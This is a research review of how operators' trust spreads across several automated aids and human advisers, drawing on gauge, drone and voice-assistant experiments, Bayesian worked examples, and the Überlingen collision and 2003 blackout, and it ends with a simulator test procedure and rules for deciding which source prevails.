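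Thirteen pilots are too few to rule out a moderate effect. A simple comparison of each pilot's ratings with and without a faulty drone would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if the effect were large, with an average drop of at least about 0.85 standard deviations of the individual drops. The error was also brief and easy to attribute to one drone. When an alarm is wrong for no visible reason, an operator has less information about the source of the error. Lyons told Dolan that the result needs replication in other groups and settings.

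*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of trust in AI more generally, also concludes that trust is specific to the agent and varies between individuals. This makes component-specific trust plausible, but does not establish whether it holds when one person supervises several near-identical aids.

### Evidence for system-wide trust

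The opposing evidence comes mostly from simulated aircraft gauges. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 participants to monitor two gauges while they followed a moving target, as if flying a drone. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Keller and Rice conclude that participants combined their experience of both aids into a single estimate for the whole system.

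Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) note in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* that the sample in this work was small and came from one university, and that with only two gauges, the poor aid made up half the system. To reduce that share, Rice and Geels (2010) used four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with an imperfect aid. They also dropped the second task and had the poor aid make misses instead of false alarms. Distrust still spread to the good aids. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, likewise report largely system-wide trust with four gauges and aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. They measured the agreement rate. Because a perfect aid is always right, a lower agreement rate with it means lower accuracy on that gauge.

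*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, 2013) describes an experiment that extended the test to eight gauges. The first of the eight aids was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. The poor aid made either only false alarms or only misses. Both kinds of error reduced participants' use of the perfect aids, but false alarms reduced it more and affected both compliance and reliance. The simple rule that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance does not fully account for this. One likely reason for the larger effect of false alarms is that they interrupt the operator and turn out to be wrong, while misses often pass unnoticed. A low alarm threshold may therefore also damage trust in the other aids, through the false alarms it causes.

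The experiment with eight gauges also casts doubt on the idea that people simply average the aids' reliability. If participants gave every aid the average reliability of the group, they would rate a 70% reliable aid and a perfect one at 85% each. The average would be 92.5% with three perfect aids and about 96% with seven, so someone who averaged across eight gauges would have little reason to treat the good aids differently from before. Participants did treat them differently, so the poor aid probably had more weight than it would in a simple average.

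Averaging would also raise trust in the poor aid, a harmful effect that the term "pull-down" obscures. An operator who thinks of eight alarms as one 96% reliable system will rely too much on the one that is right only 70% of the time. If that alarm's errors are misses, this may be more dangerous than doubting the other seven.

Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, used four simulated drones instead of gauges. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), the final report on the research programme behind that paper, describes a matching experiment with 161 students. The drones flew to their targets without help, and an automatic system labelled the vehicle in each photograph as enemy or friendly. Students could accept the label without checking it or open the photograph for up to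 2.5 seconds. All four drones were always right for some students, while for others one was right only 70% of the time. In half of the conditions, students were told each drone's accuracy beforehand and got feedback after every answer.

Without performance information, students who had one poor drone gave all four drones similar trust ratings and checked their photographs about equally often. They seem to have trusted the poor drone too much and the good ones too little. Students who had the information rated the poor drone separately. But Walliser and colleagues report that when one drone was inaccurate, these students still rated the three perfect drones as less trustworthy, and they were less accurate, checked more labels and spent longer on the photographs.

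This is the strongest evidence in the group for system-wide trust because the students had been given correct figures for every drone, though some may not have believed them. Foroughi and colleagues (2019), who tracked participants' eye movements in a similar drone task, also found a pull-down effect.

Two surveys give an idea of how much one faulty aid lowers trust in the others. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people in the United States to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the same flight without the failure. They then rated their trust in five systems from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust): the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video monitor. In the second survey, 120 people imagined a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light and rated the light, cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes.

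The failure had a large effect on the ratings in both surveys. Partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, was 0.37 for the aircraft and 0.33 for the car. These figures overstate how much distrust spread to the other systems, because they are based on all five systems, including the one that failed. The average would fall even if people lost trust in the failed system alone. The size of the drop also varied considerably between systems (partial eta squared of 0.29 and 0.30). Rice and colleagues do report lower trust in the other systems, but 0.37 is not the size of this pull-down effect.

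### Differences between people and tasks

A group average can hide opposite reactions. Chung and Yang (2026) studied how individuals judge one automated teammate in the presence of another. They found three patterns, according to Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026). Some people assimilate, meaning their trust in one agent moves towards their trust in the other. Some contrast, so a poor agent makes a good one look better. Others show no bias. Assimilation was more common than contrast.

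Suppose a site tests ten operators. Five lower their ratings of the good aids by 12 points, three raise them by 12 and two do not change them. The average drop is only 2.4 points, even though eight of the ten operators have changed their ratings of aids that have not changed. The five who lost trust may now check these aids too much, and the three who gained it may check them too little.

It is hard to predict how a given person will react. In both of Rice and colleagues' surveys, the only characteristic that predicted loss of trust was how negatively people said they felt when automation fails. It explained 21% of the variation in lost trust in the unaffected aircraft systems and 18% for the car. Age, gender, income, education and experience with automation did not usefully improve the prediction. However, Rice and colleagues measured each person's loss of trust against the average rating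 of a separate group that read about no failure. People who distrust all machines would therefore appear to have lost trust even if the failure had no effect on them, and they probably also feel negative about failures.

*Robots engage face-processing less strongly than humans* offers an explanation for assimilation, arguing that people tend to see a group of robots as interchangeable, partly because the robots are unfamiliar or people have little motivation to tell them apart. People may then extend a good first impression to the whole group as readily as a bad one. This would fit the pilots' results, since pilots have experience and a strong reason to know which drone is which.

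The demands of the task may also matter. Lopez and colleagues note that experiments that found system-wide trust often put participants under time pressure or gave them a hard main task or a second task. People who can barely keep up may have no time to track each aid's reliability separately. If this is right, a test with a light workload could show component-specific trust in operators who would distrust all their aids during an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than they can handle them.

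### When the spread is justified

System-wide trust, which most researchers treat as a fault in human judgement, is a fault only if one aid's errors provide no information about the others. The researchers programmed the aids separately in the experiments. When real aids share a sensor, a software version or a maintenance team, as they often do, an error in one is evidence about the rest.

Suppose a grid company installs two overload alarms, A and B, on different lines. They come from one production batch, and the operator knows that either both are 95% reliable or both are 70% reliable, with even odds. Before either alarm has been used, B's expected reliability is 82.5%, the average of the two figures.

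Alarm A then makes 3 errors in its first 10 checks. The chance of exactly this record is 1.0% if the alarms are 95% reliable and 26.7% if they are 70% reliable. The odds are now about 25 to 1 that the batch is the poor one, which leaves a 4% chance that it is the good one. The expected reliability of B is therefore

0.04 × 95% + 0.96 × 70% ≈ 71%

The operator is right to trust B less, even without having seen any of B's judgements. If the alarms were unrelated, A's errors would be no evidence about B, and the figure should stay at 82.5%. If the operator thought the alarms were equally likely to be alike or unrelated, the figure should fall to about 77%. How much A's errors should lower trust in B therefore depends on how likely a shared cause is.

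This link comes from the operator's uncertainty about the quality of A and B, which makes it different from the correlated errors of redundant sources. A and B monitor different lines, and once the operator knows how reliable each one is, an error by A at noon need not make an error by B at noon any more likely. *Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems In which One Channel is "Possibly Perfect"* makes a similar distinction for safety systems with two separate units. It first treats a failure of one unit and an imperfection in the other as independent, given their probabilities, and then considers the assessor's beliefs about both probabilities together.

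Direct experience of B should soon outweigh what the operator has inferred from A. If B is then right in 20 checks in a row, its expected reliability rises to about 94%, even for an operator who is certain that the two alarms are equally good. But the operator has to find out after each check whether B was right. An operator who gets no feedback on B has to keep relying on A's record, however long the shift.

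A participant who sees eight similar aids on one screen has some reason, at least at first, to suspect that their errors have a common cause. The respondents in the oxygen-mask survey knew nothing about the landing gear except that it belonged to the same aircraft, and a failed mask system may be a sign of poor maintenance by the airline. System-wide trust is harder to defend among Walliser and colleagues' informed students, who had the true accuracy of every drone and feedback after each answer. The case for calling it an error is therefore strongest in their experiment and weakest in the surveys.

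Members of a robot swarm coordinate their movements with their neighbours, so a fault in some of them can affect the whole group. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which people were less willing to rely on a swarm as more of its members degraded, even after accounting for how many targets the swarm found. Part of this caution may be sensible, since a degraded swarm could do worse on its next task. Capiola and colleagues recommend that designers show both the swarm's performance and its condition, so that people do not abandon a swarm that still works or trust one that does not.

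System-wide distrust may be what designers want at some plants. Lopez and colleagues describe a processing plant that is safe only if all its subsystems work, where operators should perhaps stop using all of them when one becomes unreliable. The FirstEnergy operators in 2003 would also have benefited from more system-wide distrust. One alarm processor served the whole network, so one alarm's failure to sound was a reason to doubt that the others were working.

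### Distrust by word of mouth

Operators also hear about aids from colleagues, sometimes before using them. Duan et al. studied this with 40 participants in two linked teams, each with two people and one AI teammate. The teams, based in different parts of the United States, flew simulated reconnaissance missions with a remotely piloted aircraft. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within a team and between teams. People formed their opinion within a team by working with the AI, but they were more vulnerable to negative word of mouth between teams. They also favoured members of their own team when judging the person who spread the opinion.

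If participants filled every human seat, 40 people make only ten pairs of teams. People in the same session influence one another, so the experiment provides less evidence than 40 independent participants would. Still, the direction of the result is plausible for control rooms, where a story about a false alarm is more interesting to pass on than a report that an aid worked normally.

Whether the listener should trust the aid less depends on what the colleague saw. A first-hand account of several errors is useful evidence. Hearing the same account three times adds no evidence, but it is easy to count it three times. Suppose an aid is either 95% or 70% reliable, again with even odds. A record of 2 errors in 10 checks brings its expected reliability to 76%. An operator who hears about those 10 checks from three colleagues and treats the accounts as separate records will put it at 71%, about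 the same as for an aid that made 3 errors in 10. A shared log with the time and channel of each error would let operators see that the three accounts describe the same errors.

*TIP* (2023) describes a practical way to measure this kind of influence. Two people and two drones searched several sites for threats, and each person was randomly assigned one of the drones in each session. After the session, both people rated their trust in each drone and in their teammate on a scale from 0 to 1. They then told each other their ratings and updated their trust in the drone their teammate had just used. The change in that rating shows how much a teammate's opinion affected someone who had no new experience of the drone. Part of their pay depended on their joint performance, so neither had an obvious reason to mislead the other.

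### Countermeasures

The most obvious remedy, feedback on each aid's performance, helps only in part. Geels and colleagues found that information and feedback improved overall performance, but agreement rates still showed largely system-wide trust. In the drone experiment that Shaw describes, feedback and accuracy figures helped students match their trust ratings to each drone's real reliability, but the students' own accuracy improved only slightly. A site that surveyed its operators' trust after introducing feedback could therefore conclude that the problem was solved when their behaviour had hardly changed.

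Another idea is to make the aids look different. In an experiment summarised by Lopez and colleagues, Kluck and colleagues (2018) gave half of their participants four similar-looking drones and the other half four drones that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Compliance and trust ratings pointed to system-wide trust in both groups. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people noticed the differences but still thought of each drone as just another drone. Varying the drones' names and suggested capabilities had no effect on the fighter pilots either, but those pilots had shown no pull-down effect to reduce. Lyons thought the missions might not have given the pilots enough reason to care about the drone types.

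Lopez and colleagues had 82 students use a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through a voice assistant. One group had a single assistant for all the rooms, while the other had a separate assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. All four controls worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. During the next 48, the living-room control failed 40% of the time and the others stayed perfect. The assistant always said whether it had succeeded. Participants rated their trust in each room's control from 0 to 100 after each block of trials.

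| Measure | One voice, first block | One voice, second block | Four voices, first block | Four voices, second block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the living-room control | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Average trust in the other three | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Trials in which participants used the living-room control | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Average for the other three | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

Trust in the three good controls rose with one voice but did not change significantly with four. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (partial eta squared = 0.17). Lopez and colleagues take this difference as evidence that separate voices encourage component-specific trust.

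This experiment is a poor basis for using voices against the pull-down effect, because no pull-down effect occurred in it. The four voices prevented a rise in trust that was arguably good. The three controls were perfect, so a trust rating of 65 was closer to the truth than 42. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the participants with one voice may have adjusted their trust to the real quality of the controls. They also mention that Ross (2008) saw a similar rise when a reliable aid was paired with an unreliable one.

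The rise may have occurred because the single assistant admitted its failures in the living room, making its reports of success elsewhere more believable. With four voices, only the living-room assistant had failures to admit. The experiment did not test this explanation. It also had no group in which all the controls kept working perfectly in the second block, so some of the rise could have come from practice.

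The effect on behaviour is uncertain. Participants with one voice increased their use of the good controls from 34% to 51% of trials, while those with four voices hardly changed theirs, but this difference was not statistically significant. Many participants preferred to set the lights by hand, which was easy and had no time limit. Trust also varied widely between people, with standard deviations of 26 to 41 points on the 100-point scale. Giving every alarm in a control room its own voice could also create a new problem, since several might speak at once.

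The multi-day studies and the pilots suggest that more experience with the aids may work better than any of these design changes. Lopez and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet tested whether longer exposure changes how people distribute their trust. For now, it seems reasonable to give operators a practice period in which they learn the result of each judgement, and to tell them which aids share equipment or software. Operators who know this can lower their trust in the related aids after an error and leave it unchanged for the rest.

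### A test procedure for one site

A site with a training simulator can test whether operators' distrust of one aid spreads to the others. The following procedure combines parts of the experiments above and adds a comparison group, which Lopez and colleagues did not have. The site should never plant errors on a live desk.

1. Use the equipment list to see what the aids share. Choose one aid to make errors, and decide beforehand whether its errors should reduce trust in each of the others. For an unrelated aid, the right amount of spread is zero.
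2. Divide the operators at random into two groups. In the first session, all the aids work normally for everyone. In the second, the chosen aid makes planted errors for one group and continues to work normally for the other. Start with false alarms, since they spread more distrust than misses did in the test with eight gauges.
3. After each session, ask the operators to rate every aid from 0 to 100 and say which aids made errors. Mator and Piper asked pilots a similar question. If operators did not notice the errors, their ratings cannot show whether distrust spreads.
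4. Use the simulator's log to see how operators treated the good aids. Count how often they acted on an alarm, how often they opened the raw readings while an aid was silent, and how long they took. Also ask which aid they would choose for the most important line, as the pilots chose a drone for the strike.
5. For the good aids, subtract the change in the comparison group from the change in the group that saw errors. If the average rating fell from 80 to 68 in the group with errors and from 80 to 77 in the other, the spread is 9 points.
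6. Plot each operator's change separately, so that losses and gains of trust do not cancel out.
7. Tell the operators which errors were planted. Otherwise, they may take their distrust of the simulated aid back to the real one.

The site can include word of mouth by asking operators who have not used the poor aid to rate it before and after a colleague tells them about it. It can test a countermeasure by repeating the procedure with new operators and comparing how far distrust spreads.

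Small groups give only a rough estimate of the spread. With ten operators in each group and a standard deviation of 15 points in their individual changes, the margin of error is about ±14 points. The 9-point result above would then be compatible with no spread or with a loss of more than 20 points. Sites with few operators could pool their results with other sites that use the same aids, or repeat the sessions over several weeks and see whether the spread fades as operators gain experience.

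## When human advisers and machines disagree

Most experiments on how distrust spreads used only machine advisers. In practice, operators also get advice from colleagues, and they may react differently to a colleague's mistake than to the same mistake by a machine. When a colleague and a machine disagree, the operator has to side with one of them.

### The same advice from "people" and "robots"

Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, gave people identical advice under different labels. Participants watched video feeds from two remote-controlled vehicles searching an office building. In each of 60 trials, both feeds showed a five-second clip, and participants reported whether each feed showed a terrorist, an unconscious civilian, a bomb or an empty room. Each feed had its own adviser, whose answer appeared on the screen. Participants could accept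 or ignore the advice, and nobody told them how reliable it was.

Ross ran the experiment with 330 participants but lost the data from one. A control group worked without advice, and every other participant had two advisers. Each adviser was right either 75% or 95% of the time, and a participant had two good ones, two poor ones or one of each. Ross told each participant with advisers that they were either two students who had done the task before, two robots of the same type, or two robots of different types.

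| Measure | 95% adviser beside an equal | 95% adviser beside a 75% one | 75% adviser beside an equal | 75% adviser beside a 95% one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 84.7% | 83.0% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Trust (1 to 9) | 7.07 | 6.84 | 5.59 | 6.03 |
| Participants' accuracy on that feed | 83.5% | 82.4% | 76.8% | 76.4% |

Agreement with the better adviser fell from 85% to 83% when it had a poor partner, a difference of about one clip in 60. Trust in the poorer adviser rose by 0.44 points when it had a good partner. Both changes are in the direction that system-wide trust predicts, but each is only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

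These results are also statistically fragile. Ross used many one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so make it easier to find an effect. With an ordinary two-tailed test, the drop in agreement is still just significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.048), but the rise in trust is not (p = 0.09). The other two comparisons, of trust in the better adviser and agreement with the poorer one, showed no reliable difference. None of the four would be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

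### How much agreement comes from being right

Ross calls the agreement rate reliance and concludes that participants adjusted it to each adviser's quality, since they agreed more with the better one. But this rate can be high even for an operator who ignores the advice. If the operator's accuracy is p, the adviser's is q and their errors are independent, their answers match in this share of trials:

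p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / 3

The second part covers the trials in which the operator and the adviser are both wrong, assuming each is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong answers. An operator with an accuracy of 80% would match the better adviser 76% of the time and the poorer one 62% of the time without looking at either adviser's answer. Ross's control group was right in 76.6% of cases, and at that accuracy the figures fall to 73% and 59%.

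Participants clearly used the advice, since they agreed with it more often than that. This does not show whether they used the two advisers differently. Suppose they gave way in 40% of disagreements, regardless of which adviser was involved. The table compares this rule with the results for participants who had one adviser of each kind.

| | 95% adviser | 75% adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement if participants ignore the adviser | 73% | 59% |
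| Agreement if they give way in 40% of disagreements | 84% | 76% |
| Actual agreement | 83% | 77% |
| Accuracy if they give way in 40% of disagreements | 84% | 76% |
| Actual accuracy | 82% | 76% |

The results are consistent with participants treating both advisers alike. The calculation assumes that participants and advisers made errors independently, but they may have failed on the same difficult clips. Even if their wrong answers always matched, participants would have given way in about 35% of disagreements with the better adviser and 37% with the poorer one. Participants did notice some difference in quality, rating their trust in the better adviser at 6.84 and in the poorer one at 6.02, but they gave way to both about equally often.

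If a system log shows that an operator agrees more often with one source than another, this may mean only that the first source is more often right. Where time allows, it is more informative to record the operator's own judgement before the advice appears and count how often the operator changes it.

### Reactions to a mistake

The labels made no reliable difference overall. Average trust was 6.3 for "people", 6.4 for different robots and 6.2 for identical ones, and the agreement rates were 79%, 81% and 81%.

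Ross expected a poor adviser to affect its partner most when the two were identical robots and least when they were people, since people are more obviously independent of each other. The trust ratings showed the opposite order. A poor adviser labelled as a person was rated 6.30 beside a good one and 5.40 beside another poor one, whereas a poor robot's rating hardly depended on its identical partner. But with about 33 participants in each group, each of these shifts has a margin of error of about half a standard deviation, so the order could easily change if the experiment were repeated. The effects on agreement were nearly the same for all three labels.

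The labels did matter immediately after an error. Ross followed each wrong recommendation with a correct one and measured how often participants agreed with the correct one. After an error on an easy clip, they agreed less often with a "person" than with a robot from the identical pair. They also agreed less often with a "person" than with the other robots, but this difference was less certain (p = 0.08). After an error on a moderately difficult clip, they agreed less often with "people" than with either kind of robot. After an error on a hard clip, there was no reliable difference between "people" and robots.

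Ross had predicted that participants would forgive people more readily than robots. Participants may have taken a person's obvious mistake for carelessness and a robot's for a glitch. They may also have missed many of the errors on hard clips, and so had nothing to forgive. The experiment did not test either explanation, and a programming fault limited this analysis to the 75% advisers. The label explained only about 5% of the variation in agreement after an error, while how obvious the error was explained about half. Still, the finding suggests a risk that operators will take a colleague's next warning less seriously after an embarrassing mistake, even if the warning is correct.

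Participants were also less likely to agree with the next recommendation after a false alarm (80%) than after a miss (95%), which fits the results with eight gauges.

Ross's experiment tested parallel aids with different labels, so it cannot predict whom an operator would believe if a person and a machine disagreed about the same event. Each adviser judged its own feed, so the two never contradicted each other, and nobody worked with one "person" and one robot. The portraits of the "people" were computer-made averages of many faces, and some participants found the man and the woman suspiciously alike. Others called them "he" and "she" in their comments, so the labels worked at least in part. But an operator can ask a real colleague for reasons, and knows they will work together again.

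### Choosing between an officer and a map

In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, Lyons and Stokes (2011) asked 40 participants to choose a route for a military convoy through a hostile city. A human aid recommended one route, while an automated map contained information that favoured another. Lyons and Stokes created three levels of risk by varying how exposed the routes were to attack. At high risk, participants followed the human less often, which suggests that they relied more on the map. However, they reported no difference in how much they intended to rely on each source.

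In 2016, Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn's *In Automation We Trust?* reported a result that seems to contradict this. In the same kind of task, 126 students each made one decision. The map showed earlier bomb sites and enemy territory, and an intelligence officer recommended a different route in a 30-second video. Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more, but their trust in the map did not depend on perceived risk. Those who found the task more demanding trusted the map less.

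Lyons and Stokes varied the risk and observed which route people took, whereas Pearson and colleagues kept the risk the same for everyone, asked afterwards how risky it had felt, and measured trust with questionnaires. Trust and behaviour can diverge, as they did for Ross's participants. Pearson, Welk and colleagues published a second report on Pearson's students, *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, which includes the routes they chose. Slightly more of the students followed the officer, but the difference was not significant, and neither risk nor workload predicted the choice.

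It is also unclear whether feeling at risk made the students trust the officer or believing the officer's warning made the situation feel riskier. The link is weak in either case, since felt risk accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust in the officer. Lyons and Stokes avoided this problem by controlling the risk themselves. However, a more dangerous route probably also looked more dangerous on the map, so participants may have followed the map because its evidence had become clearer. Pearson and colleagues also question whether the human aid's recommendations were consistent from one scenario to the next.

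Neither study compares a person and a machine on equal terms. The officer stated a recommendation aloud, while the students had to work out the map's preferred route by looking for the fewest bomb sites. Pearson and colleagues concede that the map was not true automation. The students also had no record of how often either source had been right, so there was no correct level of trust for them to reach. The studies measure something closer to a first impression than to the judgement of an operator who has worked with both sources for months.

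Professional background can change even that first impression. *Leading the Convoy*, a follow-up with the same task, compares military participants with civilians and reports that the military group perceived the situation differently and made different decisions. A site should therefore be careful about applying the students' preferences to its own staff.

### Recent studies of mixed teams

In the convoy studies, Pearson and colleagues measured trust in the officer and trust in the map with different questionnaires, so the scores cannot be compared directly. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) uses a simpler method. Participants play a student planning courses with an academic adviser who has an AI assistant. They then rate the adviser, the assistant and the two as a team on the same three statements, including one about whether they can trust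 the information presented. Control room operators could use the same statements to rate a colleague, an automated aid and the desk as a whole.

Two conference papers, *From Parts to Whole* (2025) and *Trust in the Team as a Function of Trust in Individual Agents* (2025), examine how trust in individual people and machines combines into trust in the whole team. Trust in each adviser is worth measuring separately, because a manager who asks only whether operators trust "the system" may not learn that they trust their colleagues but doubt the automated aid.

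Researchers disagree on whether trust in people and trust in machines rise together. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) attributes trust in AI to distrust in people. But among Pearson and colleagues' students, those who were more trusting in general trusted both the officer and the map more. Both patterns could exist, since the second concerns a person's general outlook and the first may concern a choice between particular advisers. A site should therefore not assume that an operator who doubts colleagues will rely on the aids, or the reverse.

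In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of quiz players gave a first answer, saw the answers of several AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then decided on a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for an AI answer picked at random. At least one AI answered 77.6% of the questions correctly, and at least one person or AI answered 81.2% correctly.

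Only 3.6% of questions had an answer that the players knew and every AI missed. Always picking a correct AI when there was one would have gained 18 points over picking an AI at random. For these teams, deciding which machine to believe therefore mattered more than deciding whether to believe one at all. Even so, they sometimes gave up their own correct answers or failed to adopt correct ones from the AI. The balance may be quite different at a grid desk, where a colleague can have information that no automated aid receives, such as a call from a power plant.

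### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

In an emergency, the operator may have only seconds to choose. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing freighter approached each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that warns pilots of nearby traffic and then, if necessary, tells them to climb or descend. It normally gives the two aircraft opposite instructions.

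The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders and radio recordings.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
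| 36 | The Tupolev starts to descend. TCAS instructs its crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing crew begins to follow TCAS |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the instruction to climb. The pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend and then gives the wrong direction for the other aircraft |
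| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb faster. The copilot mentions it again |

Pearson and colleagues cite the accident as a case of trusting a person over a machine. The crew did ultimately follow the controller rather than TCAS, but the investigation explains that choice more fully. The controller spoke first, and the crew was already descending when TCAS contradicted him. The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if he had not given his instruction earlier. He then repeated the instruction in an urgent tone, which seemed to confirm it. The repetition added no evidence that descending was safe, because he did not know that TCAS had told the Boeing to descend as well.

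The controller was alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice the company's management had tolerated for years. A third aircraft and a broken telephone connection had distracted him, and maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert on his radar. He gave his instruction at least a minute too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft. BFU lists the late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against the TCAS instruction among the immediate causes.

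The pilots' documents gave them no consistent rule. One paragraph of the Tupolev's operating manual prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS instruction. Another described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an aid when there was no contact with the controller. A third left the final decision to the pilot in command. The TCAS guide used in their training called the system a "back-up", which could mean either a last defence or something less important than the controller. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, ambiguity in the international rules had also led national regulators and manufacturers to interpret them differently.

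A consistent rule matters even more for TCAS than for an ordinary aid such as an overload alarm, which can help one operator whatever others do. A TCAS instruction to climb is safe largely because the other crew is told to descend. Even if most crews follow TCAS, one that follows a controller's opposite instruction endangers both itself and an aircraft whose crew did everything right. BFU suggests that the pilot in command may not have known that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite instruction. He may also have had high expectations of the controller or doubted whether TCAS allowed him to disobey one. BFU could not determine which reasons applied.

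### Northeastern Ohio, 14 August 2003

Almost the reverse happened in the blackout of August 2003, when operators relied on a machine while people were giving them better information. FirstEnergy's alarm processor failed at 14:14. At 14:32, the neighbouring utility AEP telephoned about a high-voltage line between the two networks that had switched off and back on. The operators had no alarm for this and, according to the NERC report on the blackout, dismissed the information without investigating why it differed from their own screens. Further calls followed, but the operators did not recognise the alarm problem until about 15:42.

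They took the silence to mean that all was well, so the caller seemed to be mistaken or describing somebody else's problem. Unlike the Tupolev crew, who chose the controller over TCAS, they did not consciously choose one adviser over the other.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the operators could have learned from the silence and the call together. Suppose that a control room normally receives 40 routine alarms in 90 minutes, or about 9 in 20 minutes, and that the chance of the alarm system being down at any given time is 1 in 10,000. If alarms arrive independently of one another, the chance that a working system produces none in 20 minutes is e^(−8.9), or about 1 in 7,000. After 20 silent minutes, the chance that the system has failed is therefore about 42%, even before the operators take the call into account.

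Now a neighbour calls to report that a line has switched off, but there has been no alarm. If 1 such call in 20 is mistaken, the call multiplies the odds of an alarm failure by 20, because only mistaken calls lack a matching alarm when the system is working. The chance of a failure is then about 94%. Without the long silence beforehand, the same call would raise that chance only from 0.01% to 0.2%, and dismissing the call would be much easier to defend.

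Real alarms come in bursts, so 20 minutes without one is weaker evidence than this suggests. But operators cannot be expected to do this calculation during a shift, or even to notice that the alarms have stopped. Software can count the minutes since the last alarm and warn the operator when the gap is unusually long. It has to run separately from the alarm processor, or it may fail at the same time.

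### Deciding which source prevails

The two accidents rule out always following the machine and always following the person. The controller lacked information that TCAS had, and the failed alarm processor could not report what the callers knew. A site therefore has to decide which source to follow in each type of conflict, based on the information each can have at that moment and the time available.

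When operators have minutes to spare, they usually have to decide whether to check further. Suppose they have the grid aid from the earlier calculations (95% hits, 5% false alarms, 1% base rate) and a colleague who judges the same line independently of the aid, with 80% hits and 20% false alarms. If missing an overload is 100 times as bad as checking unnecessarily, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an overload is above about 1%.

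| Conflict | Chance of an overload | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounds and the colleague sees no problem | 4.6% | Yes |
| The alarm is silent and the colleague suspects an overload | 0.2% | No |
| The alarm has failed and the colleague suspects an overload | 3.9% | Yes |
| The alarm is silent and the colleague reports a definite reading, with false reports in only 1% of quiet checks | 4.1% | Yes |

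The aid outweighs the colleague's general impression, but only while it is working. The operator in the second row cannot tell from the silence whether the third row applies. At this desk, a silent alarm should therefore never override a specific report until somebody has tested the alarm. Sending a test signal through the whole alarm system takes little time. The operator can also look for a reading from a separate meter, but having a second person look at the same alarm screen would add little.

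When operators have only seconds to act, they can't weigh the sources against each other, so they need a rule, set in advance, for which one to follow. BFU holds that a crew must follow a TCAS instruction because they have no better basis for a decision at that moment. The same reasoning applies to any aid that coordinates several operators, such as a system that shows two grid desks which should switch first. Everyone involved needs the same rule, in the same words and in one place. The site should remove older manuals and training material that contradict it.

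Staff also need to practise the rule. The Tupolev's pilots had attended an approved TCAS course, but it included no simulator or computer exercises. BFU points out that TCAS instructions are stressful and require a quick, correct reaction. A crew that has read the rule but never had to disobey a controller may hesitate the first time.

### Who may override, and how to say so

A rule about which source prevails needs a short list of exceptions. BFU criticises the Tupolev manual for banning manoeuvres against TCAS instructions without mentioning other factors, such as the system that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. If the aids are not ranked, a crew that receives warnings from both systems could have no permitted action. The site should consider, for each pair of its aids, what happens if they give opposite instructions.

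Outside these exceptions, who has authority depends on the time available. In a conflict that lasts seconds, the operator at the controls follows the rule, and no supervisor or outside adviser may countermand it. In a slower conflict, the operator decides after a check, and a named supervisor may overrule the decision but must log the reason. Everyone in the room should have the right to demand a check. The Tupolev's copilot, who apparently understood the system best, sat behind the pilots and had no official function on that flight.

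He twice mentioned the instruction to climb, but the BFU considers his remarks not assertive enough to make the pilot in command reconsider. With a sentence like "TCAS says climb, we are descending, follow TCAS", he would have named the source, the conflict and the action. A standard sentence also makes it easier for a junior person to contradict a senior one, because the words come from the procedure. The person in charge should have to answer by naming the source that takes precedence under the rule. "He is guiding us down" explained what the crew was doing, but not why the controller should take precedence.

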